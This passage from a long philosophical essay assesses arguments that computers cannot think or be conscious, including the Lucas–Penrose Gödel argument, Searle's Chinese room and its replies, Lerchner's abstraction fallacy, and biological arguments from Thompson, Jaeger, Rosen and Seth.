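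Chalmers rejects the Gödel argument, but he prefers not to base his objection on human error. If error were the argument's only problem, no sound system could match our arithmetical ability, and our mistakes would somehow be essential to seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible and thinks it more natural to say that we may be sound systems that can't establish their own soundness.

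### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel had said something similar in a 1951 lecture. He considered everything that an idealized human mathematician with unlimited time and memory could prove, and assumed that all of it was true. If a machine produced exactly these statements, then by the first incompleteness theorem there would be a truth that the machine would not produce and the mathematician could not prove. So either no machine matches the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve, or both.

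This is now called Gödel's disjunction. Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact" and thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, the mind does more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics can't be just our own creation, because a creator would know everything about what he had made. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

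In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf considered the possibility, which Lucas had overlooked, that we might be machines that can't know their own program. The program might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence or see that the program was consistent. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. But help in writing down the sentence is little use unless someone can also tell that the program is consistent.

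Koellner, a logician at Harvard, made the dispute precise by building on work by William Reinhardt. He used a formal system called EA_T, which combines arithmetic with principles about truth and about what an idealized mathematician can know. These principles are generous to Lucas. The idealized mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what they know, never knows a falsehood, and always knows that they know something. Reinhardt had distinguished three claims about this mathematician:

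| Claim | Can it be true under these principles? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mathematician can know | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician knows that some machine or other does this | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mathematician knows does this | No (Reinhardt) |

Gödel's theorems rule out knowing which machine one is, but Lucas needs to show that people are not machines at all. Under Koellner's principles, a person could be a machine and even know it, without knowing which one. No argument from these principles alone can prove Lucas's conclusion, so he would need a further principle about what people can know. Koellner sees none in Lucas's or Penrose's writings.

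The idealization also makes the argument less relevant to actual people. Most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so no real person knows them. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that a person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and a machine could store them. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could do, not what a dead person did. This is reasonable, but it means his claim is about a mathematician with unlimited time and memory. Nobody has observed such a mathematician, and it is hard to know whether one would stay consistent.

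### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to do without the premise that had caused Lucas trouble. He first argued, more cautiously than Lucas, that mathematicians don't use a procedure they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. He then tried to show that they could know any procedure they did use to be sound, because they could check its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers objected that a program simulating a brain needn't look like a list of axioms and rules. One can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

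Penrose's second argument comes later in the book, and many reviewers missed it. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. Given the supposition, F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. I can now see this.
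4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I am F and have added the statement that I am F, so I can prove only what F′ can.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

If I know that I am sound and suppose that I am F, it follows that F is sound, so nobody has to examine F to find it consistent. Chalmers notes that the argument shows only that I can't know that I am F. Even so, this would mean that scientists could never discover which formal system a person was.

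Chalmers traces the contradiction to the claim that I know that I am sound. He adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb, which Daryl McCullough suggested to him, to show that this claim leads to inconsistency even if I am not a machine. Suppose that whenever I can establish something beyond doubt, I also believe that I believe it, and that I know I can reason by modus ponens. Gödel's method gives a sentence H that is true exactly when I don't believe H. If I believed H, I would believe that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, because H is equivalent to my not believing it, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. But I am certain that they are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so I now believe H, and my beliefs are inconsistent.

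This argument does not involve a formal system or a program, so it would apply just as well to an immaterial mind. Penrose attributes the contradiction to the supposition that I am F, but a similar contradiction arises without it. The better conclusion seems to be that nobody can be completely certain of their own consistency. Similarly, an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect it to contain a mistake.

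The logician Solomon Feferman pointed out technical mistakes in Penrose's handling of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose responded in 1996. Small differences between assumptions matter a good deal here. Cheng gives an example, which also affects Lucas's game, in which starting with a consistent system and repeatedly adding the statement that the current system is consistent leads to an inconsistent system. Take Peano arithmetic and add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the result is still consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But the statement that this new system is consistent contradicts the false axiom, so adding it makes the next system inconsistent. Keeping every system in the sequence consistent requires a stronger assumption than the consistency of the first.

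Penrose's argument also applies the word "true" to statements that themselves contain it, which risks the kind of contradiction found in the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument*, found that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, and that its premises are then inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or add further assumptions.

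*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) tested the argument in DTK, a system that builds on Feferman's theory of truth and avoids the paradox. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. He suggested that "the mind cannot be mechanized" may itself be absolutely undecidable, if it has a definite meaning.

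Later work hasn't rescued the argument. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) defend two steps that Koellner had rejected, by interpreting the relevant formulas as about arithmetic only, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern (2018) constructs a theory of truth in which Penrose's strategy yields a sound argument, but he finds the argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of that theory.

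### What kind of machine is left

Lucas and Penrose disagree about what follows if they are right. Lucas rejects mechanism, the view that we can understand the mind through the operations of its parts. He does not rule out that engineers might one day build something so complex that it could answer its own Gödel question. But he would say they had made a mind that was no longer a machine in the relevant sense, since its behavior would not be just the sum of what its parts did.

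Penrose thinks the mind is physical but that no computer can simulate the physics it depends on. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he looked for a non-computable process in the poorly understood area between quantum and classical physics. He later proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that explaining it would require a new theory of quantum gravity. On his view, digital computers cannot think, but an artificial device using the same physics as the mind might.

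The physicist Stanley Klein objected to this proposal, arguing that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is so warm and its proteins are so floppy. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations should. Penrose thought there were other reasons to doubt that classical physics could explain consciousness, but without the Gödel argument there is much less reason to look for physics that no computer can simulate.

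### What AI mathematics does and doesn't bear on

Computer programs can now prove some difficult theorems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

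These results don't refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people at most things. A proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. No number of correct proofs will change this. The problems that AlphaProof failed to solve don't support Lucas either, because his argument doesn't depend on how many problems a machine gets wrong.

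The results do count against the looser idea that finding a difficult proof requires an insight no program could have. Chalmers had already remarked that Penrose's argument doesn't apply to the methods of everyday mathematics, only to its outer limits, where people repeatedly extend Gödel's method. Olympiad problems evidently lie well inside those limits. Even if a non-computable process in the brain helps people solve such problems, computable methods can solve them too.

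Lucas and Penrose could still say that people have a special ability to recognize when a new axiom is true, which lets them move beyond any given system. Solving Olympiad problems does not test this ability. But a program can also propose new axioms, and people, like programs, have no infallible way of checking them.

### The premises the argument needs

The Gödel argument works only if human mathematical insight is consistent. This assumption is doubtful for actual mathematicians, but more plausible for an idealized one or for the beliefs that survive careful checking.

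The argument also requires people to know that their insight is consistent. Lucas thought they do, in the ordinary sense of knowing something while admitting that they might conceivably be wrong. That is a sensible account of everyday knowledge, but it weakens the contrast with machines. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent machine from proving its own consistency, but the machine could still accept its consistency as a well-supported opinion, which is all that Lucas claims for people here.

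The remaining premise is that no single formal system captures everything people can come to see as true. Lucas held that any system we write down will leave out some clearly valid arguments. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Judson Webb both questioned how he could know this. A machine could follow any definite method he had for outdoing machines, and without such a method he couldn't prove that he would always succeed. Lucas admitted that he couldn't prove it to a determined mechanist. But he thought that a person who had seen the trick work a few times could learn it and be reasonably confident of continuing, even though nobody could write a program for doing so.

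## Searle: running a program is not understanding

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and computers can't. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a computer that could answer every question as well as a person wouldn't understand the questions.

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

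Searle's main example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. Their program used stored information about places such as restaurants to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program like Schank's could answer that he didn't. Supporters of strong AI took this as a sign that the machine understood the story.

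### The Chinese room

Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by shape alone. He doesn't know that they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They also call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program".

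After a while the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers without the rules, and those answers look equally good to them. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese just by running such a program, because a computer has nothing that he lacks in the room. He also denied that computers merely understand less than people do. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he said a computer's understanding was zero, like that of his car or adding machine. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, Searle thought, because tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe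 them as if they had purposes of their own.

### From the room to a general argument

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle turned the story into a general argument:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor guarantee them.

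Syntax here means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols mean. A program might have a rule to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule doesn't specify what the 0 stands for, and the programmer can use it to stand for anything. But when someone thinks about an election, the words in their mind are about the election because they know what the words mean. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality.

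The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Rapaport rejects that premise, and in *Semantics as Syntax* (2017) he argues that the right kind of symbol manipulation is enough for understanding language. On his account, a program understands a word by linking it to symbols for concepts, which are also linked to one another. A symbol might mean "kiwi" because of its links to the symbols for "bird" and "flightless". Searle's rule book could contain all these links, and he still wouldn't know that any of them concerned birds. So Rapaport's view can be right only if something other than Searle could understand Chinese.

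David Chalmers used a parody to object to the step from programs to running computers: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical system whose states cause one another. The parody isn't exact, because a recipe names its ingredients, while a program can run on anything that can carry out its steps, such as the old beer cans, wires and windmills in Searle's example. But Chalmers is right that there is a gap, because Searle's premises are about programs as abstract sets of rules, while strong AI is about what happens when a machine runs one.

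### Whether something else in the room understands

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the room. On this view, he does the job of a computer's central processor, and the whole system, including the rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize all of this, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

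This is known as the systems reply. One version says that the memorized program would be a separate subsystem in Searle's head, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that it gives the right answers, and he was disputing whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

The philosopher David Cole found a better reason to separate Searle from whatever might understand Chinese. Almost anyone would give the same answers to Schank's questions about restaurants, but suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. A program could even answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying that they know the other's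 language. If anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them isn't evidence that nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls this the virtual mind reply.

Jack Copeland added that a part of a person can do things that the person can't. For example, catching a cricket ball seems to require parts of the brain to solve equations that most cricketers have never heard of. Penrose sided with Searle, finding it implausible that someone's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on that person's consciousness.

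The critics have the stronger argument here. Searle's evidence is only about what he himself would notice, even if he memorizes the rules. But the critics haven't shown that there is a second mind in the room either. Searle claimed to have decisively refuted strong AI, but the systems reply shows that his thought experiment leaves open whether strong AI is true.

### Giving the computer a body

Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they think a computer in a robot body could understand. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, and a robot with cameras and arms could connect its symbols with things in a similar way. Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. The tape carries digits from a video camera, and the rule book now tells him what to do with them. He doesn't know where the digits come from, so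 for him they are just more meaningless symbols.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling digits may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every link would fail. According to the causal theories of meaning that Feser criticized, a state can have a meaning without anyone knowing what it means. Similarly, a photograph of Turing is still of Turing even if the person looking at it thinks it shows someone else. Fodor later denied that Searle in the room would be running the program at all, because a man stands between each symbol and its effect. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms.

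Tim Crane also thought that contact with the outside world might give symbols their meaning, but he pointed out that this concedes that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. That seems right. The robot reply gives up the claim that a program is enough by itself, so on that point Searle wins. He doesn't win on whether a computer in a robot could understand. The ticker tape shows that the man wouldn't learn what the symbols mean, but he is no better a guide to what a robot understands than to what the room understands. (Whether a system could learn meaning from text, without a body, is the subject of Bender and Koller's argument.)

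### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

A different program could reproduce every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions, instead of following rules about restaurants. Searle responded by imagining himself in a room full of water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons, where he follows the program to know which valves to open. He thought it was obvious that nothing in the room would understand Chinese.

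The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence has changed here. In the original room Searle could report that he didn't understand, but now he is asking readers to agree that plumbing can't understand, which is harder to rely on. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had asked readers to imagine walking through a thinking machine as big as a mill, where they would see only parts pushing on one another. But a walk through an enlarged brain would reveal no more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned Searle's argument around in this way, remarking that neurotransmitters are meaningless in themselves too. Thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time, which bear on the argument from living organisms, raise the same difficulty.

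Searle had a separate answer for neural networks, whose many simple units work at the same time. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, none of whom speak Chinese, who each do the job of one or more units. He added that one man working step by step can compute anything that a network can. So if the man doesn't understand Chinese just by computing, the network doesn't either. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a story similar to Searle's gym in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium act as a computer and discover the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

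This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a man and a network can give the same answers by different methods, just as two sorting programs can, and someone might hold that the method matters. Copeland also noticed that Searle inferred something about the network from what is true of a man simulating it. Searle himself often warned that a simulation may lack important features of the real thing.

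Searle's warning against confusing a simulation with the real thing is a better reply to the brain simulator objection than his water pipes example. A computer simulation of burning petrol won't move a car, and a simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza. Searle saw no reason why a simulated brain should be different. He believed that brains cause mental events through their particular biochemistry. Some kinds of thirst, for instance, come from neurons in the hypothalamus that fire in response to the chemical angiotensin II. A program could model this process without producing thirst.

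But some copies are the real thing, like the program that really multiplies. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and a person with artificial legs can walk. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something also duplicates it if being that thing depends only on how the parts are organized. Digestion also depends on certain chemicals, so simulating it doesn't duplicate it. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether understanding depends only on organization.

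### Other minds

According to the other-minds reply, which is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson, we should judge a computer's understanding by its behavior, as we judge other people's. Searle replied that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just computation and the right output, because those can occur without it.

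These are separate questions, but Searle's answer depends on the Chinese room showing that computation can occur without understanding. Anyone who accepts the systems reply will deny that it shows this.

Searle's view also makes it hard to explain why understanding evolved. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, understanding gave our ancestors no advantage. Searle could reasonably reply that selection can favor a mechanism because it was the one available, even if another would have worked equally well. Perhaps brains came to produce intelligent behavior through understanding, although a machine could produce it differently.

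Searle has a harder time saying whether visitors from another planet would understand language if they spoke it fluently but had nothing like our brains. He would need to know which features of the brain produce understanding.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same 1990 issue of Scientific American. They agreed with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and thought brains work more like neural networks than like rule-following programs. But they believed his argument relied on our ignorance of how minds work.

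To show this, they imagined someone trying to refute James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a magnet around in a dark room, which should produce light if Maxwell is right. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that Maxwell was wrong. But the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves; their frequency is just far too low for anyone to see them.

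The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that Searle made the same mistake by slowing mental computation down until nobody would call it understanding. Daniel Dennett goes further and regards speed as essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings won't survive. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and slow understanding does seem to count as understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

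Searle insisted that his argument didn't depend on common sense. He pointed out that electromagnetic radiation has physical properties, so it may have effects that nobody has discovered yet. Symbols, he said, have no physical properties of their own, because any material can carry them, so there is nothing comparable to discover. This is a good answer if a program is just a list of rules, but it is less convincing for a running program, which is as much a physical process as a moving magnet. The Churchlands' example shows that being unable to see how one thing could produce another is poor evidence that it can't, though it doesn't show that a computer could understand Chinese.

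### What Searle allows

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, and brains think. He even accepted that the brain is a computer in the trivial sense that a program could simulate it at some level. He considered it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking system out of another material, such as silicon, so he did not claim that only living things can think.

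Searle argues that any system that can think must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. His conclusion is therefore slightly weaker than the claim that no computer could ever think. A computer whose hardware had the right causal powers could think, but not just because of its program.

Searle also described strong AI as the claim that anything running the right program must understand. In 2002, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accepted that he had refuted this claim, but they thought he had not refuted the separate claim that someone could program a computer to meet our ordinary standards for understanding.

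The Churchlands argued that a suitably programmed computer should be able to pass Turing's test. Searle could agree, since his thought experiment assumes a program that answers perfectly. No test score could count against his argument, because whatever test a computer passes, he can imagine passing it himself by carrying out the same program without understanding the questions.

In 2001 the engineer Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because a program that could converse as well as the one it describes was science fiction. Language models have since made the scenario much less far-fetched. Schank's program could produce a sentence or two about a restaurant, while a language model can write an essay and explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Searle would say that he could do the model's arithmetic by hand without understanding anything.

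Asking a model whether it understands language doesn't show whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT first answered that it understood English and later that it didn't truly understand meaning. With a suitable rule book, Searle would hand out either answer in Chinese without knowing which one he had given.

### Whether a gate computes AND or OR

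Searle had already argued that computation isn't enough for a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he also argued that nothing is a computer in itself, only in relation to an observer who interprets it as one. Physics describes voltages but not zeros and ones, which exist only because people treat certain voltages as symbols.

A simple electronic gate illustrates his point. It has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

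| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Nothing about the voltages makes either labeling the correct one. Ross's examples of plus and quus involved numbers that a machine could never reach, but here we know everything the gate can do and still can't say which function it computes.

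Searle went further and claimed that a wall runs WordStar, an early word processor, because it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's structure. If so, it means very little to say that the brain runs a program. Explaining the mind as a program may also be circular. A reviewer of one of Searle's books explained in The New York Review of Books that ascribing a program to the brain requires a mind to interpret what the brain does, so the program can't explain the mind.

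Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland all denied that walls run programs. For a machine to run WordStar, it must be true that if someone had pressed another key, the machine would have done something different, as the program requires. A wall doesn't meet this condition, even if somebody can match its states with the program's afterward. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the way a mechanism works determines which of its states count as different digits, whether or not they mean anything to anyone. Campero and colleagues cite Chalmers and Piccinini as leading opponents of the view that whether something computes depends on the observer.

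This reply works for the wall but not for the gate, which behaves as it should under both labelings. However, both labelings describe the same causal structure, in which the output is at one particular voltage only when both inputs are. If engineers swapped the labels throughout a computer, every AND would become an OR, yet pressing a key would still light up the same dots on the screen.

Functionalists who think a mind depends on causal structure can therefore accept that the labels are up to us. The gate is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks a mind depends on which symbols a machine handles and what they mean. They need something besides the voltages to determine the symbols and their meanings, such as the links with the outside world that the robot reply relies on.

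### The abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He states that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. A transistor may settle at a stable voltage, but that doesn't make the voltage a symbol.
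2. To get symbols, someone has to decide that a whole range of voltages counts as "1". Lerchner calls this alphabetization.
3. Only a being with experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, can do this. It forms concepts such as "red" from its experiences and then assigns symbols to them.
4. So computation depends on consciousness and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner imagines a device that runs through a fixed series of voltages. One person could interpret the series as a melody, another as the same melody played backward, and a third as stock prices. He applies the argument to analog chips, robots, and neural networks, the last because digital computers store the networks' numbers as symbols. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but he thinks it never could be because of its program.

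The LessWrong post *Computation Enables Action* argues that it is absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree about brains, because he doesn't think consciousness has to be biological. He disagrees with functionalists about what computation is, and the philosophers' replies to Searle on that point apply to him too.

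Lerchner replies to Piccinini that a mechanism may have stable states, but someone outside it still has to group them into a finite alphabet. For example, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the computational description leaves out. But the next transistor may not respond to that change either, if it switches only at some other threshold. Describing the circuit takes a mind, but the transistor would behave the same way even if nobody had labeled its states.

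Lerchner also argues that what a symbol means has no effect on a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain. A neuron seems to work the same way, since it fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Lerchner would say that experience is part of the physical process in a living organism but not in a chip. He may be right, but his analysis of computation gives no reason to believe it.

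He infers that if a chip could be conscious, it would have to be conscious whatever program it was running, because only its material has causal powers. Dennett had already rejected this kind of reasoning in a 1987 reply to Searle. Programming a machine changes how its states depend on one another, so two identical chips running different programs are doing physically different things. Dennett thought that this kind of change could give something a mind.

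### Understanding, function and form

Searle's argument requires that understanding is more than function, so that a system could go through every step that a Chinese speaker's mind goes through, and respond in the same ways, without understanding anything. He later held that a state has meaning of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious. That claim would explain why function isn't enough, but the original thought experiment doesn't show that it's true. We don't settle what toddlers' and dogs' experiences are like before saying that they understand some words.

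The argument also requires that computation is only formal, so that a machine running a program does nothing more than manipulate symbols by their shapes. If running a program also gives the machine a particular causal organization, Searle has to show that no causal organization is enough for understanding, and to do that he would have to say what else the brain contributes. His example of thirst shows that the brain works through particular chemicals, but it doesn't show that nothing else could do the same, and Searle himself allowed that something else might.

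## Thompson, Jaeger and Seth: the argument from living organisms

Searle didn't say which features of the brain's biochemistry produce a mind. One answer is that brains belong to living things. An organism has to keep producing and repairing itself or it will die, so food, poison and injury matter to it. A computer can be switched off for a year and then work as before. People also choose its goals and decide which inputs are relevant to those goals, so on this view nothing matters to the computer itself.

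Evan Thompson, a philosopher, connects both cognition and experience with living bodies. Johannes Jaeger argues that no algorithm can be an agent in the way an organism is. He wrote his paper on the subject in the University of Vienna's philosophy department, but takes most of his arguments from biology. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues only that consciousness probably depends on life.

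### Autopoiesis

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, a tribute to Varela, connected this idea with Varela's later work on experience. As Thompson (2011) defines it, an autopoietic system of molecules is a network of chemical reactions that continually produces those same reactions. Some of the reactions also produce a semipermeable boundary, which lets only certain substances through. The boundary encloses the reactions and so makes it possible for them to continue. Maturana and Varela proposed that everything organized in this way is alive and that nothing else is. Thompson regards this as more precise than an open-ended list of features such as growth and reproduction. (A mule can't reproduce, but it is alive.)

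In a single cell, for example, metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids such as DNA. Conditions inside the cell allow the proteins to fold into working shapes and the fats to form membranes. The membranes maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, an arrangement called organizational closure. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, contrasts the cell with a candle flame, which also keeps itself going but doesn't build the structures that channel it.

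Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) present the enactive view that cognition depends "constitutively" on the living body. They mean that the body is part of cognition itself and does more than supply the brain with blood.

That claim alone doesn't rule out thinking computers, and Campero and colleagues assign Thompson's view their lowest degree of force. To rule out thinking computers, someone must also show that a computer can't acquire whatever an organism gains by producing itself. Jaeger tries to show this for agency, the ability to set and pursue one's own goals.

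### How an organism finds out what is relevant

Jaeger reasons in these steps:

1. General intelligence includes reasoning, solving problems and learning. It also includes using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows.
2. Organisms have goals of their own because they must keep producing themselves to survive. An algorithm's goals always come from people, even when the goal is as broad as finding patterns in a huge collection of text.
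3. An algorithm works in a "small world", where its code, data and hardware already define every problem it could meet. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems have no exact definition until someone picks out what is relevant.
4. No algorithm can do this picking out.
5. So algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, but they can only mimic the rest of general intelligence.

The fourth step relies on an infinite regress. Someone who smells smoke in a kitchen could consider the toaster, the neighbors, today's date or the color of the curtains. To look for the cause by a fixed procedure, they need a list of possibilities to search. Deciding what belongs on that list requires another list, and so on. AI researchers call a narrower version of this the frame problem, and Dreyfus thought that having a body helps people avoid it.

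Jaeger says that even a bacterium can deal with the problem of relevance. It has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins, and it swims toward the nutrients. He thinks the bacterium can do this because it has something to lose. In his view, an algorithm can't want or need anything, so nothing is relevant to it.

But the bacterium relies on a mechanism, produced by natural selection, that responds to some chemicals and ignores everything else. It didn't work out for itself what was relevant. If a built-in mechanism can stop the regress for a bacterium, it isn't clear why one couldn't do so for a program. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low also ignores irrelevant facts, such as the color of the curtains. Jaeger would say that its designers decided what was relevant, and that designers have purposes while natural selection has none. That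 may show that the robot's goals aren't its own, but not that the robot will be worse at telling what is relevant.

Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't compete with people when a problem is ill-defined or information is ambiguous, and that a purely symbolic system contains no double entendres. Yet language models can explain puns and respond to an unclear request with a clarifying question. Jaeger would call this mimicry, and he accepts that good mimicry can be useful. But then his argument is about whether a machine really has common sense, and he needs another reason to expect it to do badly at tasks that require common sense.

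### Rosen's claim that cells can't be computed

A program that simulated an entire organism would presumably reproduce how the organism picks out what is relevant. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in 1991 that any such simulation would leave something out. A machine's parts are made outside it, whereas the enzymes in a cell come from processes that depend on other enzymes in the same cell.

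Rosen expressed this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies mappings. An enzyme is like a function that turns raw materials into products. Something must produce the enzyme, so another function must have the first function as its product. The series doesn't go on forever because the cell's functions produce one another. Mathematicians call a definition impredicative if it defines something by referring to a whole that already includes it. Rosen thought that a living cell is impredicative and that no algorithm can fully capture it.

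Circularity alone doesn't prevent computation, though. Suppose that *x* is *y* plus 1, and *y* is half of *x*. Each number depends on the other, but a program can start with any guess for *x* and apply the two rules repeatedly, getting closer to the answer, *x* = 2 and *y* = 1.

In the 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss also published computable models of the kind of circle Rosen had in mind, and Matteo Mossio and colleagues did the same in 2009. They used the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, or related systems. Functions in the lambda calculus can take other functions as inputs and produce new ones, so operations can change the rules of the program they belong to. Anything written in it can also run on a Turing machine.

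Jaeger cites these models and agrees that they capture the circular dynamics of autopoiesis. He still finds Rosen's argument convincing because he thinks no simulation could capture everything an organism might do or evolve into. An ordinary program may surprise people, but its rules stay fixed, while an organism keeps creating new constraints on its own behavior that nobody could foresee even in principle. The models make this contrast less clear because they also produce new rules. Their basic rules stay fixed, but Jaeger accepts that a cell's chemistry also follows unchanging laws of physics.

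*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen by citing later work in which A. H. Louie completed Rosen's proofs. According to the paper, Louie proved that gradually accumulating mechanical parts can never lead to organizational closure. But the first cells presumably came from chemicals that weren't alive. If those chemicals count as mechanical parts, Louie's conclusion seems false. If they don't, we need to know what chemicals have that other parts lack, and whether engineers could use it. Rosen's argument therefore seems too weak to show that no program could reproduce what a cell does.

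### Seth's more cautious view

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a target article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, Seth (2025) defends biological naturalism without a proof of this kind. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls his case "not watertight" and says it may be completely wrong. He also allows that life need not be based on carbon, so an artificial system could be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense.

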